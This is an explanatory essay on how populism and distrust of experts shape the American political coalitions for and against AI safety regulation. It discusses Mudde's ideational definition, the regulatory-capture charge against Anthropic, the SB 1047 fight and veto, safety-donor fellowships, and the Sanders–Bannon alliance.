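# Populism, distrust of experts and the coalitions behind AI safety policy

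## Populism, distrust of experts, and who is fighting over AI rules

Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a good, unified people and a corrupt elite, and that the people's will should prevail. AI safety policy means rules that aim to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as compulsory testing, incident reports, outside audits, and sometimes limits on development. For years, only a small circle of specialists argued about such rules. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an essay in the Substack newsletter jasmi.news, says that by the spring of 2026 the people who cared a lot about AI were no longer necessarily those who knew a lot about it. Most people who now argue over AI rules bring older commitments about jobs, wealth, religion or the reach of government.

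The fight over AI rules is mostly American so far, and both sides use populist arguments that set ordinary people against an elite. Some politicians say that technology billionaires are forcing AI on the public and that the law has to stop them. Others say that a small group of alarmed researchers, backed by rich donors, wants to decide what everyone else may build.

### What populism is, and what it is not

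Scholars long disagreed about whether populism is a style, a way of talking or an ideology. Many now start from a definition that the political scientist Cas Mudde published in 2004, in a paper that has been cited thousands of times, according to POP (2024), a blog about populism that interviewed him. Academics call this the ideational account because it treats populism as a set of ideas. On this account, populists are people-centred, meaning that they think of the people as one body with shared good sense. They are also anti-elite on moral grounds, because they see the elite as corrupt rather than merely mistaken. Finally, they are committed to popular sovereignty, believing that the people's general will should decide policy and that courts, legislatures and the press should not override it.

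Populist ideas give a person someone to distrust but very little guidance on tax rates or chip exports. People therefore combine populism with a fuller ideology, such as socialism or nationalism, and it can appear on the left or the right. Populism also makes bargaining harder. *Populism on the American Left* (Sawyer and Moore, 2021) points out that people who see politics as good against evil tend to treat their opponents as a threat to the people's existence rather than a group to compromise with.

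Anti-elitism, or hostility to a group that appears to hold unfair power, is one component of populism and can exist without the rest. A voter who thinks Congress is full of millionaires and wants better representatives is anti-elitist, but need not believe that the people are of one mind or that judges should give way to them. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, is the usual example of a politician who is hard to classify. Neither Mudde nor Jan-Werner Müller, another theorist of populism, calls him a populist. In Mudde's view, Sanders talks about conflicting interests and does not divide the world into the pure and the wicked.

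Sawyer and Moore tested the same question on voters. They built an index of populist attitudes from the 2016 American National Election Studies survey and used regressions to see which presidential primary candidates' supporters scored high. A small group of populists did back Sanders, but traditional left-wing groups, whose views ran against populist attitudes, made up much more of his vote. Populists were much more likely to choose Donald Trump. When Sawyer and Moore split the index into its parts, support for Sanders was associated with some of them, such as anti-elitism, but not with others. Oliver and Rahn (2016), in *Rise of the Trumpenvolk*, studied campaign speeches and opinion data from the same election and also identified Trump as its leading populist. This evidence is a decade old and predates AI as a voting issue, but it is a reason to treat the label "left populist", which commentators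 apply freely to Sanders and like-minded progressives, as mainly a description of their anti-elitism.

Opposition to big business is also distinct from populism. A union can strike against a technology company over pay, and a socialist can want to nationalise it, because each sees a clash of interests between workers and owners. Neither need think the owners are evil. Populists can also be very friendly to business. In December 2025 Trump, the leader of a populist movement, gave the AI industry something it badly wanted when he signed an order telling the federal government to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold funds from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* that the order served economic elites at the expense of populist consumer protections. The order's defenders would reply that a single national rulebook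 helps the whole country compete with China.

For AI policy, the most important confusion to avoid is between populism and distrust of experts. Political scientists often call this distrust anti-intellectualism. In *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, Merkley (2020) defines it as a generalised mistrust of intellectuals and experts. Merkley found in surveys of Americans that this mistrust was strongly associated with opposition to scientific positions on subjects such as climate change and nuclear power. Populists often share the mistrust, but Merkley warns in the article that anti-intellectualism "should not be seen as a component" of populism (quoted by the podcast host Aragona in an interview with Merkley).

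Populists do not always distrust experts. Social Credit, one of the most successful populist movements in Canada, wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to work out the means. *The technocratic side of populist attitudes* (2023), a study of Spanish opinion, describes populism and technocracy (rule by independent experts) as both challenging government by competing parties. Someone who is sick of party politicians could plausibly be drawn to either or both. People can also distrust experts without being populists. A company director, for example, may think professors are useless without having any faith in the wisdom of the crowd.

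### When the elite is academic

Populism and distrust of experts do sometimes fuse. Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-related populism*, set out what the fusion looks like. The people become "ordinary people", who reason from common sense and daily experience. The elite becomes an academic one, made up of universities, research institutes and individual scientists. A science-related populist believes that this academic elite has taken two kinds of authority that belong by right to ordinary people:

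- Authority over research, meaning the choice of what to study, who studies it and who gets the money. Mede and Schäfer's example is Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, who said that legitimate research must bring taxpayers an immediate return. Cuts to public universities followed soon after.
- Authority over truth, meaning the right to say what counts as knowledge. Here the science-related populist trusts experience and common sense over experiments and theories, which look artificial and remote.

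The concept is narrower than opposition to science. Mede and Schäfer exclude ethical worries about biotechnology, religious objections to particular fields, and research that companies commissioned to contradict findings about smoking or global warming. They also distinguish people who reject the scientific method from people who accept it but believe mainstream researchers have corrupted it, and who turn to their own authorities instead.

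These distinctions apply fairly well to AI. A critic who says safety researchers exaggerate because their donors like alarming results is, right or wrong, still arguing about evidence and motives. An AI company that pays for a reassuring report is doing what tobacco companies did. A science-related populist, by contrast, says that anyone who has used a chatbot can see it is harmless, and that no researcher has the standing to say otherwise.

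### Two kinds of elite

"The elite" in an argument about AI can therefore mean two quite different groups. One has economic power: AI companies, their executives and their investors. The other has epistemic power, which is authority over what counts as knowledge, and it includes scientists, safety researchers and the regulators who rely on them. A person can resent one and trust the other, and all four combinations are easy to imagine:

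- A warehouse worker expects AI companies to pocket the savings from job cuts, and would like university scientists to inspect what they build. (Resents economic power, trusts epistemic power.)
- A shop owner admires people who start companies, and takes safety researchers for scolds who have never had to meet a payroll. (Trusts economic power, resents epistemic power.)
- A farmer fighting a data centre believes neither the company's promises about jobs nor the state engineers' figures on water. (Resents both.)
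- An accountant is happy for companies to build AI and for a government agency to check it. (Trusts both.)

Campaigners for AI safety rules can appeal to the warehouse worker by attacking the companies, while the shop owner is a natural recruit for their opponents. It is harder to predict which side the farmer would take. A law that sets up expert auditors offers little to someone who distrusts them, but a plain ban on new data centres needs no expert to run it and might appeal a good deal.

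A jasmi.news essay defines "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", which out-of-touch billionaires are pushing onto an unwilling public. This populism is aimed at economic power and has little to do with whether the products are useful.

Organisations can fall on both sides of the line. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces much of the money behind AI safety research to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. Justen, who discloses working for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, puts the funder's spending on AI risk at more than $530 million since 2016. An opponent can attack a researcher on one of those grants as an out-of-touch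 academic or as a billionaire's employee, depending on the audience.

### Why safety policy leans on experts

Much of the harm that worries safety advocates has not happened yet. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR that some researchers think an AI smarter than humans might act quickly to wipe out humanity. They think the techniques behind products such as ChatGPT have made it harder to work out how to "align" AI, or keep its behaviour in line with human interests. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that time is running out.

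A layperson cannot check any of this directly. People who live near a data centre can read their electricity bills, and parents can read what a chatbot wrote to their child, but only skilled testers with access to a model can find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Even they are studying what researchers call a "black box", a description that The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* presents as disturbing.

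The public case for safety rules has depended heavily on who vouches for it. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement offered no evidence and got its force from its signatories. Justen recounts that they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists known as the "godfathers of AI", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

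Safety laws also depend on experts for their daily operation. Someone has to decide which tests count, what level of capability is dangerous and which incidents are serious enough to report. Legislators mostly cannot make these decisions themselves, so they delegate them to scientists, auditors and agencies.

Experts also disagree about AI, so a voter who is told to trust them still has to choose which ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, at Princeton, argue that AI is a transformative but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Justen notes that many academics doubt the industry's claims that human-level AI will arrive soon.

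### The camps

Many people expect the AI safety debate to have two opposing sides, but McQue (2026), in the NPR guide *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six factions. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which publishes *The AI factions* and revises it as alliances shift. The count is one organisation's classification, but it is a good starting point. Here are the six, with added details from Justen and The American Conservative. This report uses "left populists" for the group Gage calls AI Populists.

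| Camp | Main worry | Preferred remedy | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right (Marc Andreessen, David Sacks) | Regulation protects big incumbents and helps China | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Gage; The American Conservative |
| MAGA populists (Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley) | Big Tech's power over workers, families and local communities | Limits on children's use of chatbots; curbs on data centres | The American Conservative |
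| Left populists (Bernie Sanders) | Who controls AI and who gets rich from it | Pauses on data centre building; antitrust action | Gage |
| Safety groups (Center for AI Safety) | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Binding rules and tests for leading AI companies; for some, a halt | Gage; Justen |
| AI ethics groups (Timnit Gebru, AI Now Institute) | Bias, exploited data workers and other present harms | Civil-rights protections; published documentation of models | Justen |
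| Pragmatic legislators (Ted Cruz) | Harms that voters notice, weighed against growth | Limited concessions, such as making data centres pay for their extra power | The American Conservative |

The last row is the loosest match. Gage says pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaign spending. The American Conservative's closest equivalent is a large, persuadable middle that includes most elected Republicans and usually sides with the tech right. Democrats have such figures too, including Kathy Hochul, the centrist governor of New York. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that she ordered a one-year pause on data centres after a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, had argued for three years.

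Other observers group the participants differently. Justen puts left-wing critics of AI and the ethics researchers into a single group, "Bluesky AI", named after the social network where many of them post. In an older piece, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier identified only three groups, and separated people who feared far-off dangers from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing.

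In an earlier edition of the guide, *The AI Factions*, Gage suggested that AI Populists differ from the other factions because they start from the question "who has power?" rather than from an answer to "what is AI?" By that test, MAGA populists have more in common with the left than their party label implies. According to Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?*, the wing of Trump's movement that Bannon represents fears that advanced AI will concentrate power in unelected corporate elites. Bannon also signed an international appeal to pause the development of superintelligent AI, one of the safety movement's most drastic requests.

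Party loyalty discourages Republicans from turning against AI. The tech right and the MAGA populists belong to the same governing coalition, and Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects that a Republican turn against AI would break up their alliance. Some activists are pressing for a change of course anyway. Humans First, chaired by a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, protests against data centres while professing loyalty to Trump. A source told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

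The camps often use the same words to mean different things. Gage points out that "safety" means preventing extinction to the safety groups, preventing discrimination to the ethics groups and protecting children to the MAGA camp. The tech right sees the word as cover for regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. Safety groups use "accountability" to mean testing AI models, while left populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas, so two camps can both call for accountability and want different bills.

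They can also vote together against a third bill without settling the difference. A blocking coalition agrees only on defeating a proposal, while a lawmaking coalition agrees on the text of a new law and has the votes to pass it.

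## The anti-elite case against AI safety regulation

Opponents of AI safety rules portray the people who want them as an elite, whether large AI companies seeking protection from competitors, billionaires placing staff in Congress, professors who want a veto over engineers, or censors. Some critics on the left, who want more regulation, also describe warnings of extinction as industry hype. The claims about companies and donors are specific enough to check against bill texts, lobbying positions and grant records.

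### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on so much (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

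The theory behind the charge is older than the quarrel. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, gave a clear version of it on behalf of their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (known as a16z). Successful companies begin as startups, they argue, and once they dominate a market they "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting the government to pass rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. For this to be what Anthropic is doing, three things have to be true:

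- Large AI companies want the rules.
- The rules burden smaller rivals more than they burden the large companies.
- The companies exaggerate the danger in order to get the rules.

Anthropic fits the first premise fairly well. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025), its chief executive confirmed that the company had backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, and had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard. The other big companies fit much less well. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls a minor safety provision. If safety rules benefited incumbents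 so much, one would expect more of them to have asked for such rules.

On the second premise, Anthropic's best evidence is the text of SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argues that Anthropic would be foolish to hurt startups, since tens of thousands of them are its customers. That argument is weaker, because a supplier can profit greatly from small customers while making sure that none of them grows into a competitor.

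Exemptions do not fully resolve the worry, because a law can harm a startup even if it never applies to it. Many small companies build their products on models that larger developers release for anyone to download and modify. a16z's *AI for Startups* credits such open-source releases with reducing the imbalance of power between big institutions and "scrappy upstarts". If a law made the original developer liable for whatever others did with its model, the developer might stop releasing models, and startups would lose the models they build on. This seems to be the best version of the capture argument, because it concerns how a law assigns liability and does not depend on the motives of anyone at Anthropic.

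The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, of wanting a world in which only it and the US government decided who could use the most powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports Amodei's reply on X. Amodei wrote that whether regulation entrenches big companies depends on what the regulation consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait in long queues for approval while China raced ahead.

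Amodei is right that the effect on competition depends on the rule. A company with billions in the bank can wait six months for a licence, but a startup may not survive the delay. Publishing a safety protocol costs a large company little, and exempt companies don't have to do it. Sacks's objection is therefore reasonable against compulsory approval but weak against SB 53. Kahn defends even the stricter kind of rule by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though big chains probably do find compliance easier. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant doesn't require a vast computing cluster. Amodei concedes that the cost of computing pushes AI towards concentration regardless of the law.

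The third premise is about motive, which outsiders cannot really test. But it fits poorly with Baker's other complaint, in which he blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies. A firm might accept that damage to keep out rivals, but the strategy would be expensive. A company can also be right about the danger even if it profits from the rule.

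Regulatory capture can work through weak rules as well as strict ones. In 2025, the AI Now Institute objected to SB 813, a California bill that would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to shield themselves from civil lawsuits. Such a bill is much closer to what economists usually mean by capture than a disclosure law that most of the industry did not ask for.

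### SB 1047, the test case

These arguments got their most thorough test in California in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 that February. The version that passed covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. An earlier definition, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, relied on computing power and a looser test of what a model could reasonably be expected to do. The cost threshold made it much easier for small companies to know that the bill did not apply to them.

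For the developers it did cover, the bill had these main requirements:

- Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* put it.
- It had to undergo annual audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists both duties.
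- It had to submit its safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold it liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained.

The bill also set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The cluster fits poorly with the claim that the bill was a plot against small competitors, since it could give researchers and startups computing power they could not otherwise afford. The bill aimed to prevent extreme harms, such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024).

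Startups, technology giants and several Democratic members of the US House fought California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. OpenAI opposed it. The Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Eight House Democrats wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were very concerned about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy", and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it ill-informed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that it would harm open-source developers and academic research.

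The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company that the bill would probably have covered. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. Anthropic first opposed the bill, according to the AI Now Institute, and then told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

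These positions fit poorly with the capture argument. The companies that would have paid for the audits mostly opposed them, and the company that Sacks later accused of masterminding state regulation gave the bill only lukewarm support in a letter. The open-source objection is stronger. The bill's limits on liability for models outside a company's direct control answer part of it. But Pillsbury, a law firm, noted that a developer would have had to publish, before training began, how it would test the likelihood that its model could cause critical harm. A company planning to give its model away would therefore have had to consider uses it could not stop after release.

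The dispute is also difficult to describe as experts against everyone else, because Li is as much an expert as Hinton. Legislators had to choose between them and passed the bill comfortably, by 30 to 9 in the Senate.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month, at a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce, he had said he was worried about a "chilling effect on the industry". He gave more technical formal reasons in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would face strict standards and a small one making critical decisions would face none. Finally, he wanted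 rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

The first of these grounds conflicts with the startups' claim that the bill would hurt small developers, since Newsom said it exempted them. A law that met his objection would have to cover smaller developers, which would make the capture argument much more convincing.

In his veto message, Newsom did not attack experts or call anyone an elite. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and praised the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on AI risks. He asked for more expert analysis before legislating. He also opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the AI Now Institute attributes the veto to immense pressure. Populist talk about little tech may have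 helped build that pressure, but Newsom's stated reasons were fairly conventional for a technocratic governor with a large industry to protect.

### The donor network

The Center for AI Safety's role in SB 1047 points to a different complaint, that a few rich people pay for the whole safety movement and use it to get their staff into government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Each of the three main lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a fellow funded in this way. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had announced plans to license AI and whose fellow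 had come directly from a job at OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people on loan to the government.

The money does come from very few people. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks and often criticises such funders, traces nearly all of it to Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that took over the fellowships, set out to find other donors, and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a tally of tax filings, lists several. The couple's foundation is still the largest entry, with $11.8 million in 2023. About $17.4 million more came through three charities that pass on money for other donors. The tally does not name those donors, so it is hard to tell how far the funding has spread.

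The claim that the network "places its people" in government needs more qualification. Open Philanthropy published a record of the 2022 fellowship, which cost $2,869,940 and had fifteen fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as the Brookings Institution, and five went into government, including two in the Senate. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that one fellow helped to run a federal scheme for free COVID tests and masks. Fellows and host offices choose each other after interviews. Few voters will look at the funder's website, but it lists the fellows by name, so "covert", Lazzaro's description of the influence, is a strong word for this programme.

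The argument depends on the premise that the fellows advance their donors' agenda, and the evidence for and against this is thin. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want particular policy outcomes. Any director would say the same, and instructions may be unnecessary. A programme that attracts people who already worry about catastrophic risk can shift the advice senators hear without telling anyone what to think. But if the aim was to get laws passed, the results were poor. The AI Now Institute found that Congress had made "vanishingly little" legislative progress on AI.

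Safety donors were not the only ones paying for advice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, also sent AI fellows to the Senate. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists six, some of whom had worked for Microsoft, Meta or Google. They included advisers to Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who also had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Companies spent far more on conventional lobbying. Lazzaro puts federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the companies also lobbied on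 other issues, including tax and app stores, but the gap makes it hard to see the safety network as the dominant power in Washington.

The complaint against AI safety donors has also reversed, though what they fund has changed little. The critics in Politico's report feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from immediate rules restricting technology companies. By 2025, the attack was coming from people who thought safety groups wanted to restrict those companies too much. That April, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into whether an AI nonprofit had misused taxpayer funds.

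### Rule by experts

Marc Andreessen, the other half of the partnership behind *The Little Tech Agenda*, had already attacked expertise more broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He opens with "We are being lied to" and says "we" are told that technology takes jobs, corrupts children and threatens the future. His list of enemies includes the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he describes as unelected, unaccountable and "playing God with everyone else's lives". He also lists existential risk, tech ethics and trust and safety as names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign".

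Alongside the invective, Andreessen makes an argument taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that useful knowledge is scattered among the people closest to a product and no central planner can gather it all. On this view, markets let buyers and sellers act on what they know and correct their mistakes quickly, while experts who regulate from a distance know less and suffer nothing if they are wrong. Andreessen also says that slowing AI will cause deaths that better medicine or safer cars would have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

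Hayek's point holds for most products. If a chatbot writes bad marketing copy, the customer finds out before any regulator could. The point works less well for the harms covered by SB 1047, because the victims of an engineered pathogen are neither the buyer nor the seller of the model that helped to make it, and buyers and sellers learn of the mistake only after the outbreak. The complaint about insulation from consequences can also apply to AI developers, who are unelected, as professors are. A rule that starts at $100 million in training costs would apply to almost nothing that ordinary people build.

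The manifesto is anti-elitist about academics, and its praise of "local knowledge" comes close to science-related populism. It is unusual as populism, though, because it celebrates "the great technologists and industrialists", has a section on becoming "Technological Supermen", and tells readers to reject resentment. It portrays ordinary people mostly as beneficiaries. Meyer (2023) disputed the manifesto's claim to be neither political nor utopian in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) argued that the passage on lives saved made a powerful case but that the enemies list undermined it.

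### Safety as censorship

The manifesto's list of enemies also includes "speech control and thought control". Andreessen lists "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderating what users post, alongside existential risk, and so treats a ban on offensive jokes and a test of whether an AI model will help with bioweapons as parts of one project. Conservatives who believe that social media companies silenced them can then see any AI safety rule as further censorship.

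Anthropic has had to answer the accusation that its models are "woke", or biased towards progressive views. 404 Media covered the company's response in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Anthropic's main model at the time was less politically biased than most major competitors. He also conceded that no model is perfectly balanced and that developers never fully control what their models write, so anyone can find a slanted answer.

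The fear of political control has some basis. An agency that could block a model for being unsafe might, under a hostile government, treat political opinions as unsafe. But that is an argument about which powers to give an agency and how narrowly to define harm, and SB 1047 defined harm in terms of disasters. The California bills that came closest to regulating speech that year were separate measures on misinformation and deepfakes. They dealt with content people were already seeing, and someone could oppose all of them and still want AI companies to test whether their models could help people make bioweapons.

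### Extinction talk as hype

Some of the most persistent critics of the safety movement want the government to be much tougher on AI companies. They think a company that warns its product might end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. The warning, in their view, draws attention away from harms that people suffer now and that a company might have to pay for, such as faulty or discriminatory automated decisions.

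The AI Now Institute makes a careful version of this case. It argues that in 2023 fears of extinction "often eclipsed" a long list of material harms, and that government interest in those fears brought officials closer to the industry. Most of what followed was voluntary. The British and American safety institutes developed standards and tests with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a related point in London in November 2023, on the sidelines of an AI safety summit. She called existential threats profound, then described people who had already been harmed by faulty AI systems.

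Like Sacks, these left-wing critics think fear of AI benefits the big AI companies. But Sacks concludes that the government should leave the industry alone, while they want it to enforce existing laws and write stricter ones. The two sides would therefore struggle to agree on a bill, even though they could join in mocking safety campaigners.

SB 1047 counts against the stronger claim that extinction talk is an industry tactic. If it were, companies should have welcomed a law about remote catastrophes as a less demanding substitute for laws about present harm. Most of them fought it, as the AI Now Institute itself points out. The bill also did not crowd out other AI legislation, since Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the month before he vetoed it. This evidence does not refute the weaker claim that voluntary safety schemes let companies look responsible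 while changing little, and the industry's enthusiasm for safety did fade at about the time a legislature proposed to make it compulsory.

### How a rich industry speaks as the outsider

Andreessen Horowitz invests billions of dollars, yet its founders describe startups as a "plucky group of outcasts and misfits". They can present startups as outsiders because there is nearly always someone bigger to compare them with. A startup with a hundred employees is small beside Google, and Google can seem constrained beside the federal government. Andreessen and Horowitz use both comparisons. They say startups face incumbents "out to strangle" them and agencies that favour those incumbents, and that startups "do not show up" in Washington as big companies do. During the 2024 election, they warned that Joe Biden's "administrative state" threatened to crush Little Tech (Hetzner, 2024).

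The anti-elite case against AI safety regulation has some truth in it. Founders are often ordinary engineers with an idea, and big companies have more lobbyists than they do. The case is also more persuasive because supporters of regulation, like its opponents, have billionaires on their side.

Populist politicians have reasons to go along with the case against AI safety regulation. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, argues that populist movements and large technology firms both see regulators and independent courts as obstacles. Populist leaders dislike these institutions for standing in the way of the people's will, and companies dislike them for slowing expansion. Both can benefit from a weaker regulator without sharing the same motives.

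The anti-elite pose becomes less convincing when little tech and big tech want the same thing, as they did over SB 1047. In Perault and McCune (2025), *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, two a16z officials argued that rules should cover harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. That would spare a startup training its first model, but also OpenAI and Google, and it could leave more of the burden on the businesses, many of them small, that use their models. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* says more bluntly that a16z objects to a consumer-protection agency that stops fraud because stopping fraud might hurt the firm's investments.

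Holding office makes the anti-elite pose even harder to maintain. In 2024 the investors could plausibly say that the government was against them. By October 2025 one of them, Sacks, was making AI policy in the White House when he accused a private company of having too much influence over the state. Anthropic has a similar problem. Its annualized revenue was $7 billion when Amodei answered Sacks and $65 billion by the following August, Kahn reports, so its promises to look after smaller rivals now come from a very large company that also spends money on elections.

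The public may not trust either side. Baker had asked Amodei to present AI more positively, and Amodei answered that the hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that no marketing campaign would fix. The fairest criticism of AI companies, Anthropic included, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Someone who believes that has little reason to care which group of rich technologists is the underdog.

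## The anti-elite case for regulating AI

Many supporters of AI regulation make a populist argument. They blame a culprit, usually the billionaires behind AI companies, for harming everyone else, and call on the government to stop it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, made most of this argument in a March 2026 statement. He said AI companies had already harmed children and were about to eliminate jobs and concentrate power "within a handful of billionaires and their machines". He set a movement of "ordinary Americans" against them (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the institute's press release).

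People who make the anti-elite case for regulating AI mostly agree about who is to blame, but they disagree about who gets hurt, and only some of them think AI might kill everyone.

### Who gets hurt

In Bernie Sanders's account, billionaires take workers' jobs and then spend money against the politicians who object. He told an audience in Washington in September 2026 that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs" and make it harder for young people to start a career, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*. He also challenged AI executives to stop trying to defeat candidates who want strict rules by pouring money into super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

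Sanders also talks about catastrophe. He compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, and he wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The risk of catastrophe supports this ban much more than the risk of job losses does, because a far weaker AI, which the ban wouldn't cover, could put millions of clerks and drivers out of work.

Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now hosts the podcast *War Room*, sounds a lot like Sanders. He said at the same event that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". He also warns of catastrophe. The day before, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him as saying that the oligarchs had lied about the dangers of unrestrained AI and had put "the nation and mankind in jeopardy". Unlike Sanders, Bannon supports the president, who has sided with the industry. He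 blames technology companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate, according to a Reuters story in Daily Maverick, *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), which allows him to keep treating Trump as the people's champion, misled by the elite.

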